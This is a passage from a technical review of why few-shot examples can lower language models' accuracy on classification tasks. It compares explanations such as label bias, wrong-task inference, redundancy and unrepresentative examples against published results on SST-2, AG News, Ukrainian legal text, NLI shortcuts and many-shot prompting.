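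Each example's input adds about 2 to the log odds of the wrong cluster, and its label subtracts only about 1 because the labels are so noisy. The test item's input adds another 2. With $k$ examples, the odds of the wrong cluster are therefore roughly $e^{k+2}$, so its weight is 88% with no examples, 95% with one and 98% with two. If the label noise were 1, the distance of the wrong cluster would be 4, and re-weighting would select the right one.

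In this model, the recovery happens because the wrong cluster's rule gradually shifts towards the correct one, although that cluster keeps most of the weight. The shift is slow with Lin and Lee's settings. Their formula implies that the gap closes by only about 4% over the first 32 examples and takes about 800 examples to halve. Tighter clusters would make the second condition easier to meet but slow the recovery further.

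### From regression to film reviews

The theorem concerns linear regression and a predictor that is optimal for its training data. Lin and Lee list as a limitation that their regression tasks differ from the complex, categorical tasks of real language models, and they assume that the labels in the prompt contain no noise. They also found early ascent in a non-linear version and in one with six discrete tokens, where the rule adds a fixed number to the input, but applying the result to text classification is still an analogy.

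The analogy is weakest for the best-known tasks. Extra examples can't make an optimal predictor worse on average if the tasks come from its training distribution. Lin and Lee's predictor gets worse because the prompt pairs the inputs of one familiar task with the rule of another. A similar case in text would be film reviews labeled by whether they mention the plot. The reviews would suggest sentiment classification, and the labels would have to override that suggestion.

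On SST-2, the user wants the sentiment, which is presumably also the familiar task closest to a set of labelled film reviews, so the theorem gives no reason to expect examples to hurt performance. The theorem is more relevant to CB, where two passages and a three-way label could suggest several tasks to a small base model.

The speed of recovery is also a problem. On DBPedia, the small GPT-3 had more than made up its one-shot drop by four shots. Four examples are very few for learning a new rule, especially with 14 classes. Re-weighting could work that fast if the later examples pointed to the right task, but then the first example was just a poor clue and the model didn't need to learn a task to recover.

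### The curve each explanation predicts

The five explanations predict different curves as the number of examples grows:

| Explanation | Expected accuracy as *k* grows |
|---|---|
| Label bias | Follows the mix and order of the labels; with random examples, a dip at one shot that shrinks as the mix evens out |
| Wrong task | A dip over the first few examples, then a recovery |
| Task already known | Flat or slightly below zero-shot, with little to gain from more examples |
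| Unrepresentative or too many examples | A lasting loss if the examples are unrepresentative; a rise and then a decline if there are too many |
| Faulty comparison | No typical shape; the loss changes with the prompt, the parser or the test set |

Some results from the earlier comparisons don't fit early ascent. On SST-2, the small GPT-3 improved with one example and got worse with four and eight, the reverse of the predicted order. ChatGPT's accuracy on Twitter sentiment was still falling at 30 examples. Llama 3.3 70B's performance on AG News dipped and then partly recovered, roughly as predicted, but each measurement used only one set of examples.

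Where results do fit this pattern, label bias often explains them as well, since a single example shows the model only one label. Calibration removed or shrank every one-shot dip for the small GPT-3 except the one on CB.

### Changing the examples but not the task

A better test keeps the labels correct and changes the wording of the examples. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) does this for SST-2 and other tasks. One of its examples is "I can't say this film is wonderful", correctly labelled negative. Replacing ordinary examples with reworded ones consistently lowered accuracy across model families and sizes, sometimes below the zero-shot level. The effect was stronger in smaller models and when more of the examples were reworded.

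Majority label bias and recency bias don't predict this, at least if the mix and order of the labels stayed the same. The paper's explanation is that the model infers the task, the kind of input and the decision rule from the whole set of examples. But the reworded examples are also less like the test items, so the view that unrepresentative examples are to blame explains the result about as well.

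Measurements inside a model provide more direct evidence. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) describes a task in which the model must name a product's producer, as in "Gmail: Google". Some prompts included ambiguous pairs such as "Hwasong-6: North Korea", where North Korea is both the missile's maker and its country. The researchers had linked certain attention heads, which pass information between tokens, to particular tasks, and they measured how active those heads were. The ambiguous pairs weakened the signal for naming the producer and activated the heads for naming the country.

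This is what the wrong-task view predicts, and every pair in the prompt was correct. But the experiment tested factual recall. An equivalent measurement on a sentiment prompt would show whether this also happens when examples lower accuracy on SST-2.

Accuracy also rises faster when a model only has to recognise a task than when it has to learn one. In *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024), one example raised accuracy on a knowledge task from 0 to 70%, and further examples added little. On a categorisation task, accuracy rose gradually and passed 80% only after more than seven examples. One example can be enough when the model already has the knowledge, so one misleading example could also lower accuracy a lot.

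### When the wrong task is to repeat a label

Label bias and wrong-task inference overlap when every example in a prompt has the same label. If all the examples are negative, the prompt is good evidence that the task is to always answer "Negative". Liu tested prompts with eight examples that all had the same label, which was wrong for the test items. On a task of naming categories, all six models scored 12% or less, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were shuffled. Three models tested on four tasks, including sentiment, scored below 15% on every task.

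Qwen3-8B's accuracy dropped abruptly, from 42% when seven of the eight examples had the wrong label to zero when all eight did. Liu interprets this in Bayesian terms, with the model giving the same answer every time once the evidence crosses a threshold. That makes sense, because a single exception nearly rules out a task in which the answer never changes.

An ideal Bayesian would rule out the wrong task after seeing an example that doesn't fit it, wherever that example appeared in the prompt. In Liu's test of order, however, such an example helped at the end of the prompt but not at the beginning, as recency bias predicts.

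### Whether language models update like Bayesians

The whole Bayesian account has trouble explaining why the order of the examples matters. If the examples are independent draws from one task, their order carries no information and shouldn't change the prediction, but it did in GPT-3 and many later models.

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested a related requirement called the martingale property. If a model reads some data and then adds data points it generated itself to its prompt, its predictions should stay the same on average, because it has learned nothing new about the world. Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all violated the property in some of the synthetic tests. Predictions held steady over short runs of generated data but drifted over longer ones. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

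Other researchers still defend the account. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends it to large models and again treats a prediction as inference over hidden concepts. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) develops a theory in which uncertainty about the task limits how well a model can do with a short prompt.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian prediction and ask how much the deviations cost. They had Qwen2.5 models predict the next symbol in random sequences and compared the probabilities with those of an ideal Bayesian. After 256 symbols, the 7-billion-parameter model lost only 0.020 bits per prediction with two possible symbols and 0.039 with four. (Both figures come after mixing a 1% uniform guess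 into the predictions.)

These small losses come from prompts with far more data than a few-shot prompt contains. When the same model continued a list of number pairs, it lost 0.131 bits after 100 pairs but 0.388 after 25. The Bayesian description therefore fits worst for short prompts, which are the ones the wrong-task view is meant to explain. It may still help predict which examples will mislead a model, but be less useful for predicting how far accuracy will fall.

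Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked models to state their beliefs as evidence came in, for example in a game of 20 Questions. The models generally broke Bayes' rule, but came much closer to following it when they could reason and run code before answering. This bears only indirectly on classification, because stated beliefs are not the same as the implicit inference behind a few-shot answer.

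Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) studied how models weigh a task description against examples in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* They measured a description's value as the number of extra examples that would lower the error by the same amount. In their test, the prompt listed a few numbers from a noisy source and asked for the next one. The description gave a range for the source's true average. For an ideal predictor, the most precise description would be worth about 35 examples.

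Without reasoning, none of the tested models gained even a third as much from the description as the ideal predictor did. They relied too much on the few numbers they had seen. With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B used the description about as well as the ideal predictor.

Most classification prompts ask for a label straight away. If models also give instructions too little weight in these prompts, a few misleading examples could outweigh a clear statement of the task. This would fit Qwen3-8B's results on TREC, where examples hurt when the model answered directly but helped when it reasoned first. But Nguyen and colleagues tested numerical estimates, and an instruction to sort questions into six named classes may be much harder to override.

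The instruction is not always more reliable than the examples. Nguyen and colleagues also told models that the description had a 10% chance of being wrong, which reduced its value to an ideal predictor from about 35 examples to five. Most of the remaining value came from checking the description against the numbers. With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 did this about as well as the ideal predictor, but without reasoning, the description was worth only about one example to them. So good examples can also correct the model's idea of the task when an instruction is vague or out of date.

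## The view that capable models already know the task

A good example can correct a model's interpretation of the task only if that interpretation was wrong or vague. A capable instruction-tuned model often gets the task right from one clear sentence, so on this view examples add little. They still lengthen the prompt (Ovcharov's few-shot prompts were five to eight times as long as the zero-shot ones), and they can bias the model towards a label or suggest a different task. If the benefit shrinks as models improve and these drawbacks don't, examples will eventually do more harm than good.

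### What a clear instruction already settles

A base model often has to work out from the examples what the task is, which label names it may use and how to write the answer. Instruction tuning trains a model to get all of this from an instruction. OpenAI's guide *Prompt engineering*, which recommends GPT-5.5 as the default model, includes a sample prompt with an instruction to label product reviews Positive, Negative or Neutral and to output a single word with no formatting or commentary.

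One sentiment prompt has three labeled examples. Two of them, in which one customer loves some headphones and another complains of terrible service, give a modern model almost no new information. The third, "Battery life is okay, but the ear pads feel cheap", is labeled Neutral, although many people would call it mildly negative. It is more useful because a model can be good at recognizing sentiment without having any information about where a particular user draws the line between two labels.

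Instructions also work less reliably than this view assumes. Lim and Lim asked 20 instruction-tuned models multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, and told them which symbols to answer with. On average, only 65% of the answers used a permitted symbol. Adding three examples raised the average to 71%, but the change was not statistically significant. The share rose in 12 of the 20 models, with no steady trend by size. Among the Qwen models, it rose for those with 1.5, 3, 32 and 72 billion parameters and fell for those with 0.5, 7 and 14 billion.

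Whether examples helped depended on how well a model already followed the answer format without them. Seven models used a permitted symbol more than 85% of the time without examples, and adding examples lowered that share in six of them. Of the other 13, 11 improved, including two 70-billion-parameter Llama models that went from under 48% to over 83%, so even a large model could need help with the format. These were knowledge questions, though, and they don't show how much examples add to a sentiment prompt.

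Lim and Lim's results also allow a more direct test. If instruction tuning makes examples redundant, it should raise zero-shot accuracy more than few-shot accuracy. They compared five instruction-tuned models with their base versions on MMLU-Pro. Averaged over the three sets of symbols, tuning raised accuracy by 5.4 points without examples and by 4.5 points with three examples. Mistral 7B accounts for the entire difference. For the other four models, tuning helped slightly more when the prompt had examples, so this test gives the view no real support.

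### A classifier fine-tuned on the task

A model fine-tuned on the task itself is the extreme case of a model that already knows the task. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing The Limit of LLM Capacity for Text Classification*, built a classifier called RGPT from Llama 2 7B. They fine-tuned the model in seven rounds, each time giving more weight to texts the previous round's model had misclassified. The prompt also included the previous model's answer and error rate. Llama 2 scored 60.5% on SST-2 before this training, and RGPT scored 98.68% with no examples in the prompt.

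| Dataset | 0 shots | 1 shot | 3 shots | 10 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 98.68 | 98.97 | 98.31 | 97.95 |
| MR | 94.27 | 94.65 | 94.11 | 93.52 |
| AG News | 97.61 | 98.01 | 97.57 | 96.60 |
| Ohsumed (23 medical topics) | 77.41 | 77.83 | 77.32 | 76.85 |

(The paper's text gives the third setting as five examples, but its table gives three.)

These changes are tiny. On the 1,821 test items of SST-2, RGPT classified about five more reviews correctly with one example and about 13 fewer with ten. Still, accuracy rose and then fell on all four datasets, so the small loss at ten shots is probably real. However, the loss may come from a mismatch with RGPT's training, which used prompts without examples, rather than from redundancy.

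### Models trained to reason

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, usually after training that rewards correct final answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gives the broadest warning against examples, reporting that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" the performance of its reasoning model. The paper advises users to describe the problem directly and specify the output format. It gives no scores to support the warning and doesn't say which tasks it means. Most of its benchmarks test maths, programming and general knowledge.

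The best measurements also come from maths. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested instruction-tuned models on school word problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH), with prompts that all told them to reason step by step. For strong models such as Qwen2.5 72B, adding eight worked solutions rarely improved on the instruction alone, whichever of several methods the researchers used to select them. Solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen2.5-Max worked better than ordinary ones but still gave little or no gain over zero-shot. Weaker and older models, such as Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 2 7B, improved substantially with examples.

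Cheng and colleagues then replaced half of the tokens in the worked solutions with "XXX". In most settings accuracy barely changed, and Qwen2.5 72B sometimes did slightly better with the damaged examples. The model seems to have relied on the instruction and largely ignored the examples. This is good evidence that examples can become redundant, but only for maths. It also suggests redundant examples are close to harmless.

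On a classification task, DeepSeek-R1 did much better with examples. Huang and Wang (2025), in *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1*, asked models to sort about 550 Amazon reviews into five grades, from "Strongly Negative" to "Strongly Positive". Accuracy was as follows:

| Model | 0 shots | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.8 | 81.1 | 79.7 | 84.4 | 91.3 | 86.6 | 82.6 |
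| GPT-4o | 71.3 | 68.8 | 70.2 | 78.0 | 79.5 | 86.6 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.9 | 71.1 | 77.0 | 80.8 | 80.6 | 79.7 | 81.3 |

DeepSeek-R1 beat its zero-shot score at every shot count, so the company's warning doesn't hold for this task. With five examples, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two small reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (8 and 14 billion parameters) scored slightly below their zero-shot results. Each shot count had only one set of examples, and DeepSeek-R1's score fell nine points between 30 and 50 shots, which suggests that the exact shape of the curve is unreliable.

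Examples could also have added a lot on this task, because the instruction listed the five grades but didn't define the boundaries between them. Much of the difficulty was in telling neighbouring grades apart. GPT-4o labelled 39 of 339 strongly positive reviews as merely positive and never labelled a positive review as strongly positive. GPT-5.2's results on irony and sarcasm, described earlier, also count against a general rule that examples are less useful when a model reasons first, since they helped it more when it reasoned first than when it answered directly.

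### What the providers advise

OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, a guide to models such as o3 and o4-mini, advises users to try a zero-shot prompt first and add examples if the output requirements are more complex. It warns that examples that don't match the instructions may produce poor results. An OpenAI help article recommends the same order more generally, with fine-tuning as the last step. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* warns that instructions carried over from older prompts can add noise, but this concerns telling the model too much about how to work, so it isn't evidence against labelled examples.

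Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* is more favourable to examples. It describes them as one of the most reliable ways to steer the format, tone and structure of Claude's output, and says a few good ones improve accuracy and consistency. A version of the same guidance recommends three to five examples.

The two companies disagree less than this may suggest. OpenAI aims its zero-shot-first advice for o3 and o4-mini mainly at complex, multi-step problems, and its general guide uses a sentiment classifier to illustrate few-shot prompting. Both companies also see examples as a way to control the form of the output. Measuring accuracy with and without examples on a particular classification task gives better evidence than either company's advice.

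### Zero-shot accuracy and the gain from examples

If examples only supply what a model lacks, models with higher zero-shot accuracy should gain less from them. Ovcharov's results on Ukrainian news topics appear to confirm this. In the table, rank 1 is the lowest value, and some of the published gains differ by 0.1 from those calculated from the rounded scores.

| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Gain | Zero-shot rank | Gain rank |
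|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 6.9 | 54.4 | +47.5 | 1 | 10 |
| Falcon3 7B | 28.9 | 58.3 | +29.4 | 2 | 7 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 32.4 | 58.3 | +26.0 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 33.3 | 56.9 | +23.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 35.8 | 73.0 | +37.3 | 5 | 9 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40.0 | 75.0 | +35.0 | 6 | 8 |
| Nemotron 8B | 51.0 | 77.0 | +26.0 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 56.9 | 59.3 | +2.5 | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.8 | 72.5 | +14.7 | 9 | 3 |
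| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.3 | 55.9 | −2.5 | 10 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation uses the difference *D* between each model's two ranks. The squared differences add up to 287.5, so for *n* = 10 models

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum D^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 287.5}{990} \approx -0.74$$

That looks like strong support, but much of it is arithmetic. The gain is the few-shot score minus the zero-shot score, so a high zero-shot score lowers the gain by definition. Suppose the two scores had nothing to do with each other. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between zero-shot accuracy and gain would then be

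$$-\frac{\sigma_z}{\sqrt{\sigma_z^2+\sigma_f^2}} = -\frac{16.3}{\sqrt{16.3^2+9.1^2}} \approx -0.87$$

where $\sigma_z$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of the zero-shot and few-shot scores in the table. The actual Pearson correlation is −0.84. The relationship is therefore no stronger than two unrelated sets of scores would produce.

Correlating the gain with the average of the two scores avoids most of this problem. That correlation is −0.56, or −0.30 without Mistral 7B, whose zero-shot score was below chance. With so few models, neither figure is clearly different from zero.

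The 100% ceiling adds to the effect, since Llama 3.3 70B could have gained at most 41.7 points, which is less than Mistral 7B gained.

A strong model can also lose accuracy where a weak one gains, even if examples affect both in the same way. Let *z* be zero-shot accuracy, *r* the share of wrong answers that the examples correct, and *d* the share of right answers that they spoil. Then

$$\text{gain} = (1-z)\,r - z\,d = r - z(r+d)$$

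If few-shot examples correct 30% of a model's wrong answers but make 10% of its right ones wrong, a model with 40% zero-shot accuracy gains 14 points, while one with 90% loses six.

The three Qwen3 models support this view better than the overall correlation does. Their zero-shot scores rose with size, from 35.8% to 40.0% to 57.8%, while their few-shot scores were all between 72% and 75%. The largest model could apparently do some of the task without the examples that the smaller ones needed. But this is one model family on one task, and Gemma 3 12B gained only 2.5 points from examples, while Qwen3 32B gained 14.7 from almost the same zero-shot score.

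### Why redundancy can't explain a 27-point loss

If a model has nothing to learn from the examples, *r* is close to zero and so is the gain. Redundancy doesn't predict *d*, though. A model that ignored redundant examples would lose nothing, but two examples cut Llama 3.3 70B's score on AG News from 90.7 to 63.5. If we treat macro F1 as accuracy, they spoiled at least 30% of the answers the model would otherwise have got right.

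Knowing the task should even protect a model from misleading examples. In the previous section's Bayesian calculation, a model that assigned 97% probability to the right task lost less than four points to a misleading example.

To look for signs of redundancy inside the models, Ovcharov measured how much the examples changed each model's internal state at the point where it answers, then subtracted the change caused by random text of the same length. The remaining change was larger in models that gained more from examples (a rank correlation of 0.65 on the news task, or 0.50 without Granite). It was smallest in Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, the two models whose scores changed least. This is what we would expect if redundancy explained small effects, but Llama classified only five fewer articles correctly with examples on this task. Nobody has reported the same measurement for its much larger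 loss on AG News.

The deliberation that Dwivedi and Soni propose would be another cause of that loss. On their account, it makes the answers longer and less accurate when the prompt has one or two examples. With more examples, the repeated short answers return the model to the required format, and accuracy partly recovers.

Their own data fit this explanation poorly. They limited answers to 20 tokens, which left little room for visible reasoning. Their first parser also failed more often as they added examples, which they attribute to wordy answers. It failed on 62% of answers with two examples and 76% with five, while the corrected score rose from 63.5 to 78.5. If a return to short answers had caused the recovery, the failure rate should have fallen.

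Dwivedi and Soni also sort the models by how well they know the task beforehand and how easily examples disrupt them. They class Llama 4 Scout's prior knowledge as weak and GPT-4o-mini's as strong, although Llama 4 Scout had the higher zero-shot score (87.7 versus 84.5). They infer that a model is easily disrupted from its loss of accuracy, which is what they want to explain.

So the view must also explain why a capable model's answers change when it sees examples it doesn't need. The examples could shift its preference among labels or lead it to infer the wrong task. The model's prior knowledge of the task would then explain only why the examples corrected too few answers to offset the ones they spoiled. Separate counts of corrected and spoiled answers would show how much the small gain and the damage each contribute to the result. Ovcharov tests significance with McNemar's test, which uses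 both counts, but his results table gives only the net change.

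## The view that the examples misrepresent the data or are too many

Examples can change a model's answers even when it doesn't need them, because the model may treat a small sample of the data as typical. On this view, accuracy falls when the sample represents the test items poorly or the prompt contains more examples than the model can use well.

### What a handful of examples can get wrong

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) found that examples help largely by showing a model the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the overall format. Any of these can mislead the model. For instance, long, formal reviews are a poor guide to tweets. Surface features can also mislead it. If every negative example happens to mention price, the model may treat any mention of price as a sign of negative sentiment.

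Examples can also give a false idea of how common each class is. Suppose a model has to decide whether a court granted or denied a claim. By Bayes' rule, the odds for a decision *x* are

$$\frac{P(\text{granted}\mid x)}{P(\text{denied}\mid x)} = \frac{P(x\mid \text{granted})}{P(x\mid \text{denied})}\times\frac{P(\text{granted})}{P(\text{denied})}$$

Suppose also that courts grant 230 claims for every 15 they deny, and that the wording of this decision is three times as likely in a denial as in a grant. The odds that the claim was granted are then 1/3 × 230/15, or about 5 to 1. A model that took its class frequencies from one granted and one denied example would get odds of 1/3 and answer "denied". With four granted examples and one denied, it would get odds of 4/3 and answer "granted".

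### Ukrainian court decisions

Those frequencies come from *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text*, another study by Ovcharov. Seven models classified court decisions by type of case (civil, criminal, commercial or administrative) and by outcome. The few-shot prompts had three examples. If a task had rarer classes, the examples came from those. The table gives accuracy on 273 decisions.

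| Model | Case type, zero-shot | Case type, few-shot | Outcome, zero-shot | Outcome, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Super 3 | 98.9 | 94.5 | 96.0 | 83.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.4 | 98.5 | 93.8 | 67.8 |
| Nova Pro | 98.2 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 92.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 95.6 | 94.9 | 91.6 | 85.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98.9 | 92.7 | 91.2 | 91.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.5 | 96.0 | 89.7 | 81.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 95.2 | 95.2 | 86.8 | 89.7 |

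Examples lowered accuracy in eight of these 14 model-task pairs. The study's total of 12 losses in 21 pairs includes four on a third task, extracting legal citations, where no score changed by more than half a point. Examples sometimes hurt a model on one task and helped it on the other. Qwen3 235B lost 26 points on outcomes but gained one on case types, while Llama 4 Maverick lost six points on case types and gained slightly on outcomes.

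In the outcome task, the courts granted 230 of the 273 claims, so a program that always answered "granted" would be right 84.2% of the time. With examples, three of the seven models did worse than that. Qwen3 235B got 88 claims wrong, and at least 45 of those must have been granted claims, because only 43 claims had any other outcome. The examples came from the rare outcomes, so they gave a false picture of the class frequencies, which would produce this kind of error.

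Ovcharov tested this explanation on the two models with the largest losses. The new prompts had five examples in roughly the natural proportions, four granted and one denied:

| Model | Zero-shot | Three examples from rarer outcomes | Four granted, one denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Super 3 | 96.0 | 83.2 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 93.8 | 67.8 | 67.4 |

Using realistic proportions in the examples did not help either model. If the models had been taking class frequencies from the examples, they should now have answered "granted" more often, and a model that always answered "granted" would have scored 84.2%. But Qwen3 235B still mislabelled at least 46 granted claims. Majority label bias does not explain this result either, because it would also have favoured "granted".

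The new set had no examples of two outcomes, "closed" and "left without consideration". But those made up only 28 of the 273 decisions, so getting all of them wrong would have lowered the score by about ten points, which can't explain a 26-point loss.

Ovcharov concludes that a mismatch in distribution is not the main cause and suggests that Ukrainian grammar is. Ukrainian words take many forms, and a few examples might bias the model toward the forms they contain. The conclusion about distribution holds for class frequencies, at least in these two models, but the ablation didn't test whether the texts of the examples were typical. The grammar explanation is doubtful. Ukrainian examples raised scores by 24 points on average in Ovcharov's other study, on news topics, so they can't be harmful in general.

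Rewording the instructions didn't remove the loss. When given examples, Qwen3 235B scored 49.1% with the original Ukrainian instructions and 60.1% with either English instructions or longer Ukrainian ones that numbered the options. The longer Ukrainian instructions helped as much as the English ones, although Ovcharov takes the improvement with English as a sign that the language of the prompt matters. Elsewhere, the paper reports 67.8% for what seems to be the same prompt that scored 49.1%, so the size of the loss is uncertain by almost 20 points, though it is large either way.

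### Inference items that defeat a word-overlap cue

A better case for mismatch comes from natural language inference. In most inference datasets, a second sentence that reuses the words of the first usually follows from it, so a model can do well by looking for shared words. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, used three sets of items on which this shortcut fails half the time:

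- In the word-overlap set, the second sentence uses only words from the first. "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer" does not entail "The actor encouraged the lawyer".
- In the subsequence set, the second sentence is an unbroken run of words from the first.
- In the constituent set, it is a complete clause of the first. "Unless the president saw the professor, the student waited" does not entail "The student waited".

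The experiment tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, with three kinds of prompt: one with no examples, one with three random examples from MNLI (the ordinary inference dataset), and one with examples from the same set as the test items. The table shows accuracy separately for items where the second sentence follows from the first (entailment) and items where it doesn't.

| Test items | Zero-shot | MNLI examples | Examples like the test items |
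|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, entailment | 69.5 | 93.3 | 86.3 |
| Word overlap, non-entailment | 83.8 | 38.7 | 90.3 |
| Subsequence, entailment | 58.6 | 91.3 | 81.7 |
| Subsequence, non-entailment | 58.3 | 23.3 | 56.3 |
| Constituent, entailment | 67.5 | 96.7 | 82.3 |
| Constituent, non-entailment | 40.2 | 9.3 | 35.0 |

MNLI examples lowered accuracy on the non-entailment items by 31 to 45 points but raised accuracy on ordinary MNLI items from 56.7% to 61.7%. Examples similar to the test items recovered most or all of the lost accuracy.

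Averaged over entailment and non-entailment items, matching examples beat the zero-shot prompt on all three sets, by 12, 11 and 5 points. Yuan and colleagues write that the matching examples still did worse than no examples, but that is true of only two rows in the table, the non-entailment items in the subsequence and constituent sets. The results therefore support the mismatch view more strongly than the paper's summary suggests.

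These results also look a lot like label bias. MNLI examples raised accuracy on every entailment row and lowered it on every non-entailment row, so the model must have answered "entailment" more often. The accuracies imply that the share of "entailment" answers rose from about 43% to 77% on the word-overlap set, from 50% to 84% on the subsequence set and from 64% to 94% on the constituent set. These increases of 30 to 34 points could as easily come from a general preference for "entailment" as from a stronger reliance on shared words. The matching examples may also have changed the mix of labels in the prompt. Counting the model's answers on ordinary items with little word overlap would help separate the two explanations.

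The effect varied widely between models. With MNLI examples, ChatGLM3-6B labeled every item in all three sets "entailment". On the non-entailment items of the word-overlap set, Llama 2 70B Chat fell from 40.7% to 3.6%, while the 7B version rose from 40.0% to 75.3%. GPT-4 barely changed on two of the sets and gained 12 points on the non-entailment items of the third.

### Over-prompting

Even typical examples might do harm if there are too many. Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) call this over-prompting in *The Few-shot Dilemma*. They gave seven instruction-tuned models between 0 and 160 examples of software requirements, which specify what a program should be like. Functional requirements describe what the program must do, such as delete a conference room from a list, and non-functional requirements concern qualities such as speed or security.

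They used two datasets. PURE has only these two classes, while PROMISE also divides the non-functional requirements into types, for 12 classes in all. They picked examples in three ways: at random, by similarity of meaning to the test item, and by TF-IDF, which favours examples that share the test item's more distinctive words. TF-IDF worked best for nearly all the models. With it, performance changed as follows when they added examples:

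| Model | PURE, 2 classes | PROMISE, 12 classes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Peak at about 5–20 examples, then a gradual decline | No significant drop |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Peak at about 5–20, then a gradual decline | No significant drop |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Levels off | Still improving between 120 and 160 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Peak at about 5–20, then a gradual decline | Steep decline |
| Gemma 3 4B | Peak at about 5–20, then a gradual decline | Steep decline |
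| Mistral 7B | Keeps improving | Weighted F1 steady; macro F1 rises, then falls |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Declines from the start | Steep decline, worst beyond 80 |

Tang and colleagues plot these declines but don't state their size. They also describe each decline relative to the model's peak, and a score can fall from its peak while staying well above zero-shot. Chance matters more on PROMISE, which had only 125 test items, a fifth of its 625 requirements. With that many items, a score near 90% has a standard error of almost three points. PURE has about ten times as many, so even a small decline there is more likely to be real.

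Llama 3.1 8B peaked at a weighted F1 of 95% with 10 to 20 examples when separating functional from non-functional requirements in the PROMISE dataset. This was one point above the best fine-tuned classifier in the comparison.

With TF-IDF selection, a ten-example prompt contains some of the closest matches to the test item, while a 160-example prompt has to include many less relevant examples. This makes it hard to blame worse results on the number of examples alone. *Data Curation Alone Can Stabilize In-context Learning* (2022) also shows that selection can matter. It fills the prompt of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter base model, with as many random examples as will fit, between 8 and 24. This did better than three or four random examples on most tasks, though not on AG News. Even so, the paper finds an advantage in choosing a few examples carefully.

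Over-prompting also can't explain the smallest model's drop in score, which came with the first example and shrank as more were added. Binkhonain and Alfayaz (2025), in *Are Prompts All You Need?*, tested five models on PROMISE with one, three and five random examples. When the smallest, Llama 3.2 3B, had to separate functional from non-functional requirements, its macro F1 fell from 67 with no examples to 40 with one, then rose to 53 with three and 61 with five. A program that always answered "non-functional" would score about 37, so with one example the model may have been giving nearly the same answer every time.

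The same examples greatly helped larger models. With five examples, Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 65 to 92 and GPT-4 Turbo from 53 to 88. Even Llama 3.2 3B improved, from 68 to 80, when sorting non-functional requirements into ten types. Binkhonain and Alfayaz tested on only a tenth of each dataset, about 60 requirements for the two-class task, but the choice of test items can't explain gains and losses of more than 20 points.

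### Hundreds of examples

Many-shot prompting uses hundreds or thousands of examples, which became possible once models could handle longer prompts. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, tested it on five classification datasets with 6 to 151 labels. For a version of Llama 2 7B adapted to 80,000-token prompts, going from 10 to 1,000 examples raised accuracy by 36.8 points on average and by as much as 50.8.

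With randomly chosen examples, they found almost no over-prompting. Across five models and five datasets, accuracy with the longest prompt was at most 2.3 points below the best accuracy at any length. When they chose examples that shared words with the test item, the largest gap was 5.2 points. Reordering the examples changed fewer than half as many answers with 1,000 examples as with ten. But order still mattered when the examples were grouped by label, which lowered accuracy by 25.7 points with 1,169 examples from a dataset with 151 labels.

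Bertsch and colleagues favour the explanation that the model uses the labels of examples similar to the test item, rather than working out a general rule from the whole set. To test this, they let each example draw only on a small block of neighbouring examples, while the test item could still draw on all of them. On a set of banking questions with 77 labels, blocks of 50 examples were enough to keep 95% of the normal performance. If the model relies mainly on close matches, more examples help because they make a match more likely.

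Other studies also found that more examples help with classification. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024) reports that all 11 open-weight models it covers improved steadily on classification as the number of examples grew, while results on science and symbolic reasoning were less predictable. *In-Context Learning for Text Classification with Many Labels* (Milios, Reddy and Bahdanau, 2023) found that only larger models made consistent use of longer prompts.

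Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found clearer limits in *LongICLBench*. They tested 15 models with one to five examples per class on datasets with 28 to 174 classes. Most models improved on the same banking questions, but gained little more after three examples per class. On harder tasks, such as naming the relationship between two people in a dialogue, only GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o kept improving. The others did best with prompts of about 13,000 to 25,000 tokens. With 174 classes, nearly every model scored close to zero.

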